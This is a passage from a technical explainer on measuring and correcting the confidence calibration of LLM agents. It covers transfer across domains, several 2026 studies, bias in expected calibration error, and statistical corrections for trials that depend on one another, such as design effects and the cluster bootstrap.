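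ECE can also rise when confidence does carry information about the task. The recalibrated agent from the earlier example of 100 tasks reports a confidence of 0.70 or 0.45 and is calibrated where its success rate is 0.60. It reports 0.70 on 70% of its successes and 45% of its failures. Suppose these percentages stay the same on 1,000 harder tasks, of which it completes 300. It then reports 0.70 on 210 successes and 315 failures, a success rate of 0.40, and 0.45 on 90 successes and 385 failures, a success rate of 0.19. Its ECE rises from 0 to 0.28, but its AUROC is still 0.625, because AUROC compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each.

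When only the success rate changes in this way, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, a calibrated confidence $c$ should become $c'$, where

$$\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \frac{c}{1-c} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, used this formula to measure how much of a transfer failure the success rate explains. The study's predictor reads the beginning of a coding agent's trajectory and forecasts the result, so that an evaluator can stop the attempt early. Cao used ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, training the predictor on nine and testing it on the tenth, with each agent held out in turn.

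When the predictor stopped an attempt because success looked nearly certain, its confidence exceeded the success rate by only 0.019 across all agents, but by 0.186 for GPT-5 mini. Correcting for that agent's actual success rate reduced the gap to 0.142, so the success rate explained only part of it. When Cao compared pairs of unfamiliar agents under one shared predictor, their corrected gaps usually differed little, by a median of 0.018 for forecasts of success, and only a few agents had large errors. The result for GPT-5 mini couldn't be confirmed on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, because the predictor never reached the 0.95 confidence required to forecast that agent's success.

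A higher ECE in one domain may therefore mean only that its tasks are harder. The same problem affects comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) finds that models with the better raw ECE or Brier score often no longer score better once the comparison controls for accuracy.

### Designing a test over several domains

Evaluators should fix the domains and their tasks before seeing the results, because drawing the boundaries afterward can hide errors or create them. Each domain needs enough tasks for its own estimate. With 200 independent tasks, a success rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and reducing the margin to 5 points takes nearly 400 tasks. Those counts cover only one level of the agent's confidence, so a reliability diagram with ten bins needs many more. Evaluators should report the success rate, mean confidence, ECE,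 Brier score and AUROC for each domain alongside the pooled figures.

An evaluator has to hold out whole domains to test whether recalibration transfers to new ones. Splitting the tasks at random within each domain only tests whether the correction works on new tasks from the domains used to fit it. A benchmark with eight domains allows only eight tests on an unfamiliar domain, even if it contains thousands of tasks.

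Domains usually differ in several ways at once, which makes a failure hard to explain. Some comparisons that change one factor at a time are:

| Factor | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Subject | Chemistry and history questions with similar success rates, in the same format and with the same tools and grader |
| Difficulty | Easy and hard tasks from one subject |
| Answer format | The same questions with and without answer options |
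| Tools | The same tasks with web search, with a code interpreter and with neither |
| Grader | The same finished attempts, graded by a program and by a person |

*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* keeps the question format the same across its six domains by using one template, "Name one X that satisfies Y". *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trains on PopQA and tests on TriviaQA, both sets of factual questions with free-form answers. Afrin and Shihab's eight domains, by contrast, range from code graded by unit tests to summaries graded by word overlap. That variety is realistic, but it makes the cause of any one failure unclear.

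### A calibrator that reads whole trajectories

In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu test transfer between eight benchmarks. Their method turns the token probabilities from an agent's whole trajectory into 48 numerical features. Nineteen describe how confidence changes from step to step, 14 describe the first and last steps, 10 describe how much the probabilities vary within steps, and 5 describe the length and shape of the trajectory. A logistic regression maps these features to a probability of success. One version keeps all 48 features. The other uses a lasso penalty, which sets weak weights to exactly zero, and keeps 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark.

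The agent wrote Python code to call tools such as web search. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain factual questions, and those in StrategyQA have yes-or-no answers. MATH-500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) test harder reasoning and expert knowledge. GAIA contains assistant tasks that require planning and several tools. Zhang and colleagues used 500 tasks from each benchmark, except for GPQA (448) and GAIA (165), and removed the answer options from GPQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers.

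These are results for GPT-4.1 on three benchmarks, with the lasso version in the last row:

| Score | ECE, SimpleQA | ECE, GPQA | ECE, HLE | AUROC, SimpleQA | AUROC, GPQA | AUROC, HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 | 0.424 | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.698 | 0.610 | 0.628 |
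| Trajectory calibrator | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

The ECE of verbalized confidence was more than five times as high on HLE as on SimpleQA, while its AUROC fell only from 0.655 to 0.614. We would expect this when tasks get harder and confidence doesn't fall enough. Temperature scaling couldn't fix this on HLE because it divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, which can pull 0.9 toward 0.5 but never below it.

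The calibrator had an ECE of only 0.031 on HLE, but it seems to have learned little there beyond the agent's success rate. When a score is too high by roughly the same amount on every task, its Brier score is about $\text{ECE}^2 + \pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the success rate. The last-step token score had a Brier score of 0.561 and an ECE of 0.686, so $\pi(1-\pi) \approx 0.561 - 0.686^2 \approx 0.09$, which implies that the agent solved about 10% of the questions. A constant forecast of 0.10 would then have a Brier score of 0.090, the same as the calibrator's. The calibrator's advantage on SimpleQA and GPQA is more convincing because it also ranked attempts better there.

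The grader adds some uncertainty, since it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a checked subset. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of successes, a true success rate of 10% is measured as 14%. That four-point difference is larger than the calibrator's ECE on HLE.

To test transfer, Zhang and colleagues fitted the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it to another without further training:

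| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted on the target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
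| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on HLE to a difference in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice and HLE requires more open-ended work. The AUROC results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that HLE has a much lower success rate. The transferred calibrator ranked HLE attempts as well as one fitted on HLE, so the features still worked, but its probabilities were far too high for a benchmark where nine in ten attempts fail. On GPQA the ranking got worse too, so a change in success rate can't fully explain the result there. Zhang and colleagues credit the good transfer from MMLU-Pro to StrategyQA to similarly short answers, but similar success rates could also have produced it.

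The full set of results is less encouraging than this selection. For GPT-4.1, lasso calibrators fitted on one benchmark and applied to another had an average ECE of 0.24 over all 56 ordered pairs, compared with 0.07 when fitted on the target benchmark. Transfer gave the lower ECE in only 5 of the 56 pairs. Average AUROC fell much less, from 0.72 to 0.66. The worst pair was HLE to MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.75, because the calibrator was fitted on problems that the agent almost always failed and applied to problems that it mostly solved. Transfer error also varied widely for GPT-4o, where a calibrator fitted on MATH-500 had an ECE of 0.03 on StrategyQA and 0.46 on HLE.

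Pooling benchmarks can make a calibrator look better than it is. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues combined 3,446 trajectories from seven benchmarks and fitted a calibrator to the mixture using all 48 features. The AUROC was 0.843, compared with 0.617 to 0.788 on the individual benchmarks. The additional training data may have helped, but the features may also have indicated which benchmark a task came from, which helps predict failure because an attempt at HLE is much more likely to fail than one at MATH-500. The five features for length and shape reached an AUROC of 0.783 by themselves.

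GAIA was the test of a general calibrator. Zhang and colleagues fitted it on the other seven benchmarks and applied it to GAIA unchanged:

| Calibrator tested on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step token probability | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| Fitted on GAIA, lasso | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| Fitted on the other seven, lasso | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator had the lowest ECE, and Zhang and colleagues call it a potential "universal reliability layer" for agents. But the calibrator fitted on GAIA did better on both other measures, and it had at most 165 labelled trajectories to learn from. The general calibrator's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. The experiment shows that training on a varied mixture transfers much better than using the raw token score, but one held-out benchmark isn't enough to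 show that this would hold on others.

### A few labels from the new domain

Developers can often label a few tasks in a new domain, and Afrin and Shihab measured how much that helps. They studied language models acting as judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct. Thirteen judges scored answers in eight domains, for a total of 1,176 transfers from one domain to another.

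Afrin and Shihab's main set covers eight small open judges and 448 transfers from one domain to another. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain gave a worse Brier score than no correction in 34% of transfers, and temperature scaling fitted on the old domain did so in 13%. Fitting the temperature on just 16 labelled examples from the new domain lowered this to 9% and gave the largest average improvement of any method they tried. Platt scaling may have done worse than temperature scaling because its intercept can absorb the old domain's success rate and carry it into the new one.

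Better judges benefited less from corrections fitted on another domain. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another domain raised the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by 0.052. Each domain had only 40 items, with 24 used for testing, so the averages are more reliable than the result of any single transfer.

Unlabelled tasks can't replace those labels without further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary domains that look identical, where the chance of success is 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. Any method that uses only the tasks and scores gives the same estimate for both, so it is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

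### Web search and code execution

Tools can change an agent's confidence as well as its success rate. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one prompted to use a tool, and one trained by reinforcement learning to use it. The tool was web search for factual questions (Natural Questions and HotpotQA) and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The paper compared mean confidence on the questions all three got wrong, so differences in the mix of questions couldn't affect the result.

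| Test | Tool | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% |
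| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code execution made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may become more confident simply because it searched. This is plausible, but the experiment changed the subject along with the tool. Testing both tools on the same tasks would separate the two effects.

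Confidence in wrong answers is only part of calibration. Without search, the model answered 15.5% of Natural Questions correctly. If its overall confidence was close to the 0.88 it reported on failures, its overconfidence gap was about 0.72. The trained search agent had an ECE of 0.528, so search probably brought confidence closer to the success rate on this test, because accuracy rose more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same method gives an estimated gap of 0.67 without search, and the ECE with search was 0.699, so calibration did not improve there.

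Xuan and colleagues then added calibration to the training reward. With stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $1 + \beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)$ and a wrong one earns $-\beta_2 q^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating

$$q = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2(1-p)},$$

which equals $p$ only if the two weights are equal (or $p$ is 0 or 1). The design guarantees that any right answer earns more than any wrong one. A simpler reward, one point for a right answer minus the squared error of the confidence, lacks this guarantee: with zero confidence, a right answer and a wrong one both earn nothing. Under that simpler reward the 3-billion-parameter agent reached an ECE of 0.027 on SimpleQA Verified, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 21.2%.

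With the new reward, the agent maintained its accuracy, at 36.6%, and its ECE on SimpleQA Verified was 0.192, compared with 0.610 after ordinary training. It had trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the improvement carried over to a new set of questions, though these were also factual questions answered by search. A code-using agent trained with the same reward had an ECE of 0.057 on MATH-500 but 0.573 on AIME 2024, which is also a math test but much harder.

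### Question types on commercial models

*Confidence Bench* covers stronger models. It has 50 questions of each of four types, which are meant to provoke different kinds of error. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on precise arithmetic. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to report 25% confidence, as a random guesser would, but were right more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall but slightly underconfident on unknowable questions, so its pooled gap understates its overconfidence on the first two.

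Fifty questions per type is a small sample, even with three runs of each. A random guesser's score on 50 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so part of the apparent underconfidence on unknowable questions could be luck. The human volunteer got 28% of the unknowable questions right.

In the word-recall trials, some OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models declined to quote from copyrighted books, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. These trials are calibrated by construction, so a model that refuses often can look better calibrated on word recall than its actual answers justify.

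A model's calibration can differ greatly between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 on *Confidence Bench* and 0.391 on *MSQA* (2026), a set of factual questions from many languages and cultures. The best-calibrated model in *MSQA*, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort, still had an ECE of 0.341, and most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence. The two tests differ in language and format as well as in the cultural knowledge they require, since *Confidence Bench* is in English and offers four options. Asking the *MSQA* questions with answer options would show how much of the gap in ECE comes from the format.

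## Testing calibration when trials depend on one another

Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE of 0.086 on *Confidence Bench* doesn't by itself show that the model is miscalibrated, because even a perfectly calibrated agent almost always has an ECE above zero on a finite set of trials. To interpret a measured ECE, an evaluator needs to know how large a value chance alone would produce. The standard methods for estimating this assume independent trials, but trials in agent benchmarks are often dependent.

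### The ECE of a perfectly calibrated agent

Suppose an agent attempts 100 independent tasks. Its confidence scores are all very close to 0.7, and its chance of success on every task really is 0.7. The evaluator sorts the tasks by confidence into ten bins of ten. A bin with exactly seven successes adds nothing to the ECE, but that happens only 27% of the time. With six or eight successes the bin is off by 0.1, and because ECE uses absolute differences, errors in opposite directions add up instead of canceling. If $X$ is the number of successes in a bin, the expected difference is

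$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{X}{10} - 0.7\right| = \sum_{k=0}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{10-k} \left|\frac{k}{10} - 0.7\right| \approx 0.11.$$

The ECE is the average over the ten bins, so its expected value is also about 0.11. Roughly one calibrated agent in twenty would have an ECE above 0.16.

For $N$ trials in $M$ equal bins, each with a success rate near $p$, a good approximation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,M}{N}}.$$

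The expected ECE of a calibrated agent halves when the number of trials quadruples and doubles when the number of bins quadruples. With 1,000 trials in ten bins, it is 0.037. Two studies that use different numbers of trials or bins can therefore report different ECEs for equally well-calibrated agents. The overconfidence gap doesn't have this bias, because its positive and negative errors cancel, so it averages zero for a calibrated agent at any sample size.

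### Debiased estimates and confidence intervals

The bias is easier to remove from the squared-error ECE, which averages the squared distance from the diagonal instead of the absolute distance. Its square root is on the same scale as ordinary ECE. Write $e_i = y_i - c_i$ for the difference between outcome and confidence. In a bin of $n$ trials, the squared distance is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right)^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i e_i^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i \ne j} e_i e_j.$$

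The sum of squares is positive however well calibrated the agent is. The products of different trials average zero if the agent is calibrated and the trials are independent. The remedy is to keep only the products. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, did this for tests of calibration, and Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use a slightly less biased version:

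$$T = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{n_m(n_m-1)} \sum_{i \ne j \in B_m} e_i e_j.$$

In a bin of ten trials at a confidence of 0.7, nine successes contribute 0.030 instead of the raw 0.040, and seven contribute −0.023 instead of zero. A true squared error can't be negative, but the estimate has to allow negative values. Without them, it would not average zero for a calibrated agent.

Sun and colleagues built a confidence interval around $T$. Using it to tell calibrated models from miscalibrated ones is difficult because the random error in $T$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a miscalibrated model and $\sqrt{M}/N$ for a calibrated one. Their method starts from the usual normal interval for a miscalibrated model and adjusts it to exclude negative values. It then includes zero in the interval whenever $T$ is small enough for a calibrated model to have produced it.

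Many papers instead use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing trials with replacement and recomputes the measure. In simulations with 100 trials, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true value much too rarely when the calibration error was small. This is probably because a bootstrap sample contains some trials twice, and the product of a trial's $e_i$ with itself is always positive. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval for the root of the squared-error ECE ran from 3.0% to 11.3%, which suggests miscalibration, while the interval from Sun and colleagues' own method ran from 0 to 8.3%.

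They also asked four open language models to state their confidence in their answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about business ethics. The ordinary ECEs were 0.37 for Llama-2-7B, 0.14 for Llama-3-8B, 0.09 for Qwen3-8B and 0.07 for Qwen3-14B. Only Llama-2-7B was significantly miscalibrated by their interval. The other three may still be miscalibrated, since a test with 100 questions could easily miss an error of several points. The intervals are approximate here because the theory assumes that scores spread over their whole range, but stated confidence often takes a few round values.

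### Simulating a calibrated agent

An evaluator can also simulate the ECE that a calibrated agent would get by chance. She keeps the confidence $c_i$ of every trial, draws a new outcome that is a success with probability $c_i$, and computes the ECE of the simulated trials. After several thousand repetitions, the share of simulated ECEs at least as large as the measured one is the p-value for the hypothesis that the agent is calibrated. Statisticians call this consistency resampling, and some versions also resample the confidence scores. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* that the method works with any estimator of calibration error. The older Hosmer-Lemeshow test relies on a chi-squared approximation for one statistic.

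The T-Cal test of Lee and colleagues computes the debiased estimate with 2, 4, 8 and more bins, and rejects calibration if any estimate is too large. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides the 5% among the different numbers of bins. Wide bins average over more trials, but errors can cancel inside them that narrow bins can reveal. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration if the success rate may vary arbitrarily fast with confidence. If the relation is reasonably smooth, the smallest error the test can detect shrinks roughly as $N^{-2/5}$, so halving it takes nearly six times as many trials.

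A classifier can fail a significance test for calibration while another with a higher ECE passes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Lee and colleagues' tests rejected calibration for one recalibrated classifier with an ECE of 0.62% but not for another with an ECE of 1.13%.

| Method | What it assumes besides independent trials |
|---|---|
| Debiased squared-error ECE | At least two trials in each bin that counts |
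| Sun and colleagues' interval | A smooth relation between confidence and success rate, scores spread over the whole range, and many trials per bin |
| Simulated outcomes | Nothing further when the hypothesis is perfect calibration |
| T-Cal | Continuously varying scores, and a smooth relation for the guarantee that it detects large errors |

### How trials come to share their luck

Trials can depend on one another at several levels. The steps of one trajectory share its final outcome, so a trajectory with 30 steps gives 30 trials but only one success or failure. Reruns share a task. *Confidence Bench* repeats every question, and a model that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. Different tasks may come from the same software repository, where an unusual build system can cause the agent to fail every time. Forecast errors can share a cause even when the subjects look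 unrelated. If an agent predicts next year's growth in twenty countries, one recession may make every forecast too high.

It is an error to pool repeated measurements from one unit as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the ecologist Hurlbert's term for this error, "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

Which unit counts as independent depends on the claim. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) argue in *Model validation in machine learning* that it must match whatever will be new when someone uses the system. If the claim is about new patients, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units. Similarly, a developer who will use an agent on unfamiliar repositories has to treat the tested repositories as a sample, but one who will use it only on the 40 repositories it was tested on does not, because the choice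 of repositories then adds no uncertainty.

### The design effect

Let $d_i = c_i - y_i$, so that the overconfidence gap $G$ is the mean of the $d_i$. Suppose the $N$ trials form $b$ clusters of $m$ trials each, every $d_i$ has variance $\sigma^2$, two trials in the same cluster have correlation $r$, and different clusters are independent. The variance of one cluster's total includes $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

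$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i\Big) = m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\,r\sigma^2.$$

Adding the $b$ clusters and dividing by $N^2 = (bm)^2$ gives

$$\text{Var}(G) = \frac{b\,\big[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2\big]}{(bm)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big[1 + (m-1)r\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys that interview several people in one neighborhood. Dividing $N$ by it gives the effective sample size.

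For example, an agent might attempt 10 tasks in each of 40 repositories, with a correlation of $r = 0.2$ between trials in the same repository. The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 400 trials carry as much information about the gap as 143 independent ones. If the agent reports a confidence of 0.76 on every task and succeeds on 70% of them, the gap is 0.06. Treating the trials as independent gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/400} = 0.023$, which puts the gap 2.6 standard errors from zero and would be strong evidence of overconfidence. The corrected standard error is 0.038, which puts the gap only 1.6 standard errors from zero. A test at the 5% level that ignored this correlation would reject about 24% of calibrated agents in this situation.

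The same number of trials can carry very different amounts of information, depending on how the evaluator distributes them:

| Repositories | Tasks in each | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 400 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.2 | 333 |
| 80 | 5 | 1.8 | 222 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.8 | 143 |
| 10 | 40 | 8.8 | 45 |

Adding more tasks from the same repositories has diminishing value. As $m$ grows, the effective sample size approaches $b/r$, so with 40 repositories and $r = 0.2$ it cannot exceed 200.

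Large gaps usually remain significant after correcting for dependence between trials. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex's gap after execution was 0.39 on 100 tasks, or about eight standard errors assuming independence. The design effect would have to be about 17 to make that gap insignificant at the 5% level. Dependence is much more likely to make differences of a few points insignificant.

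Clusters are rarely the same size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, replaces $m$ with the size-weighted mean

$$\tilde m = \frac{\sum_j m_j^2}{\sum_j m_j},$$

where $m_j$ is the size of cluster $j$. If 10 of the 40 repositories have 31 tasks and the other 30 have 3, the average size is still 10, but $\tilde m$ is 24.7. The design effect rises to 5.7 and the effective sample size falls to 70. Using the average size would have overstated it by a factor of two.

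Noonan also shows that a dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In an experiment on a collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median of a score and about 621 for estimating its 95th percentile. The relevant correlation is that of the quantity under study. In a set of reading questions grouped by paragraph, a model's raw scores had an estimated correlation of about zero within paragraphs, but whether those scores exceeded a high cutoff had a correlation of 0.064. An evaluator of calibration should therefore estimate $r$ from the differences between confidence and outcome, not from the confidence scores alone.

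### What clustering does to ECE

Suppose a calibrated agent's confidences are all near 0.7, and the ten tasks in each repository get almost the same confidence, so they fall into one bin. With ten bins of 40 tasks, chance alone would give an ECE of about 0.058 if the tasks were independent, and about 0.097 if outcomes within a repository had a correlation of $r = 0.2$.

Debiasing doesn't remove the increase, because the product $e_i e_j$ for two trials from the same repository no longer averages zero. In this example the debiased squared-error ECE would average 0.0097, as if the agent had a real calibration error of about 0.10. The evaluator can remove that bias by leaving out same-repository products. The estimate will still have a larger variance than the formulas behind Sun and colleagues' interval and T-Cal give, so their thresholds no longer apply.

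If each repository's tasks are instead spread evenly over the bins, each bin contains few tasks from any one repository, and the expected ECE stays near 0.058. But when a sample happens to include many repositories where the agent succeeds unusually often, accuracy rises in all the bins together, so the ECE varies more from one sample of repositories to the next.

### Calibrated agents can make correlated errors

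Calibration doesn't measure whether tasks succeed or fail together. Suppose an agent can complete all ten tasks in a repository if the software installs correctly, and none of them if it doesn't. Installation works in 70% of repositories, and the agent can't tell in advance which ones. A confidence of 0.7 on every task is perfectly calibrated, even though the success rate within each repository is either 0% or 100%.

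The correlation comes from something the agent doesn't know. If it could check the installation first, it would report 1 or 0 and have no errors left to correlate. Feedback has a similar effect. Suppose the agent learns each result before it gives the next confidence, and each confidence $C_j$ is the true probability of success given all the earlier results. For any earlier trial $i$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_i - C_i)(Y_j - C_j)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_i - C_i)\,\mathbb{E}[Y_j - C_j \mid \text{earlier results}]\big] = 0.$$

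The errors are then uncorrelated. Most benchmarks give the agent no results between tasks, so this argument doesn't protect them.

### Calibrated experts who fail the test

Researchers who combine the judgments of human experts face the same problem. In Cooke's Classical Model, a widely used method, experts answer a set of test questions whose true values the analyst already knows. For each quantity an expert gives a value that she thinks it has a 5% chance of falling below, then does the same for 50% and 95%. If she is calibrated, the true values should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares the observed shares $s_k$ with these probabilities $p_k$ through

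$$2N \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

and looks up the p-value in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. That p-value is the expert's calibration score, and it helps decide how much weight her forecasts get.

The chi-squared distribution is right only if the questions are independent. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated calibrated experts on correlated questions. He placed the questions at random on a square and gave nearby ones a correlation of up to 0.8, which faded with distance. The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected calibrated experts when the correlation reached furthest:

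| Questions | Design effect | Standard test | Corrected, true correlations known | Corrected, correlations estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 14.3% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 30 | 3.02 | 39.1% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 4.40 | 57.1% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| 100 | 7.86 | 68.4% | 3.4% | 8.9% |

The standard test rejected calibration between 2.9% and 6.1% of the time when questions were independent. When questions depended on one another, adding more made the test less reliable, because the apparent evidence grew much faster than the real evidence. The 100 questions in the last row provided about as much information as 13 independent ones.

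Calleo's simplest correction divides the statistic by the design effect before looking up the p-value, which is equivalent to replacing the number of questions with the effective number. This correction is approximate because dependence inflates some parts of the statistic more than others. The corrected columns in the table come from a more accurate method, which simulates correlated outcomes for a calibrated expert and compares the measured statistic with the simulated ones.

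An evaluator can do the same for an agent. For trial $i$ in repository $j$, she draws

$$W_{ij} = \sqrt{\rho}\,S_j + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $S_j$ is a standard normal number shared by the whole repository and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is a separate one for each trial. She marks the trial a success if $W_{ij}$ falls below the point that a standard normal number falls below with probability $c_{ij}$. Every simulated trial then succeeds with exactly its stated probability, but trials in one repository tend to succeed or fail together. The correlation $\rho$ has to be larger than the correlation she wants between outcomes. At a confidence of 0.7, $\rho$ must be about 0.33 to give $r = 0.2$.

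The correction also makes miscalibration harder to detect. With 30 independent questions, the standard test detected 54% of experts whose estimates were off by half a standard deviation. Under fairly strong dependence, the corrected test with known correlations detected only 26%. No valid test based on this statistic could do better, because the questions contained less information. When the questions were independent, estimating their correlations lowered the detection rate from 54% to 46%.

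Calleo then applied the standard test to 453 experts from 45 published studies, and 75% of them scored below 0.05. Assuming a design effect of 2 lowered this to 53%, so many would still look badly calibrated. In three studies whose questions repeated the same kinds of quantity across regions and periods, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions were equivalent to about 11 to 13 independent ones. Adjusting for dependence raised the score of one expert on terrorism and conflict from 0.015 to 0.079, above the usual cutoff for rejection. Under two other reasonable models of the dependence, her score was 0.043 or 0.017, so the data aren't enough to decide whether the test should reject her.

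The 68% error rate comes from experts giving ranges for numerical quantities and shouldn't be taken as typical of agent benchmarks. The cause is the same in both cases, though, and how much harm it does depends on the correlation and the cluster sizes.

### Estimating the correlation

The usual estimate starts from two standard errors for the gap. One treats the trials as independent. The other comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which adapts clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model benchmarks. Applied to the gap, its formula is equivalent to

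$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\Big(\sum_{i \in \text{cluster } j}(d_i - G)\Big)^2.$$

The clustered standard error sums the deviations within each cluster before squaring, so it grows if trials in a cluster tend to err in the same direction. The squared ratio of the clustered to the ordinary standard error estimates the design effect. Subtracting 1 from this squared ratio and dividing by $\tilde m - 1$ gives an estimate of $r$.

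If the formula did not subtract $G$, an agent that was uniformly overconfident by 0.20 on independent tasks with a success rate of 0.7 would appear to have $r = 0.16$, and the correction would make its overconfidence harder to detect. But the subtraction also removes some of the real correlation from the estimate, especially when there are few clusters. With five repositories of ten tasks and a true $r$ of 0.2, the estimate would be about 0.15 on average. Calleo used a more complex estimator designed to reduce this bias and still got a median design effect of 3.79, when the true value was 4.40.

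The estimate of $r$ is also noisy. For 40 repositories of ten tasks, a standard approximation for normally distributed data gives a margin of error of about 0.1. An estimate of 0.2 is therefore compatible with values from 0.1 to 0.3, which correspond to design effects from 1.9 to 3.7. Over that range, the gap of 0.06 would be between 1.9 and 1.4 standard errors from zero, so the conclusion here doesn't depend on the exact value of $r$. When it does, the evaluator should report results for several plausible values.

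If an agent's success rate differs between repositories but its confidence doesn't, no estimator can settle whether the difference counts as correlated luck or as miscalibration within each repository. It counts as luck if the repositories are a random sample from a large population and the claim is about that population. If each repository is a domain defined in advance, the agent is miscalibrated in each of them.

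### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap gives a standard error without a formula. The evaluator draws 40 repositories with replacement from the original 40 and keeps every task in each, counting the tasks twice if she draws a repository twice. She computes the gap on this sample, repeats both steps several thousand times, and uses the standard deviation of the gaps as the standard error. The method also works for the Brier score and AUROC, whose standard errors have more awkward formulas. Suvarna and colleagues used it with tasks as the clusters, resampling each task with all 32 of its attempts.

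When clusters are nested, an evaluator should resample at the highest level over which she wants to generalize. For example, if tasks are grouped by repository, resampling whole repositories keeps together all the tasks in a repository, all the attempts at each task and all the steps in each attempt, so she doesn't need to estimate the correlation at each level separately. Resampling tasks would account for the correlation between attempts at the same task, but not between tasks in the same repository.

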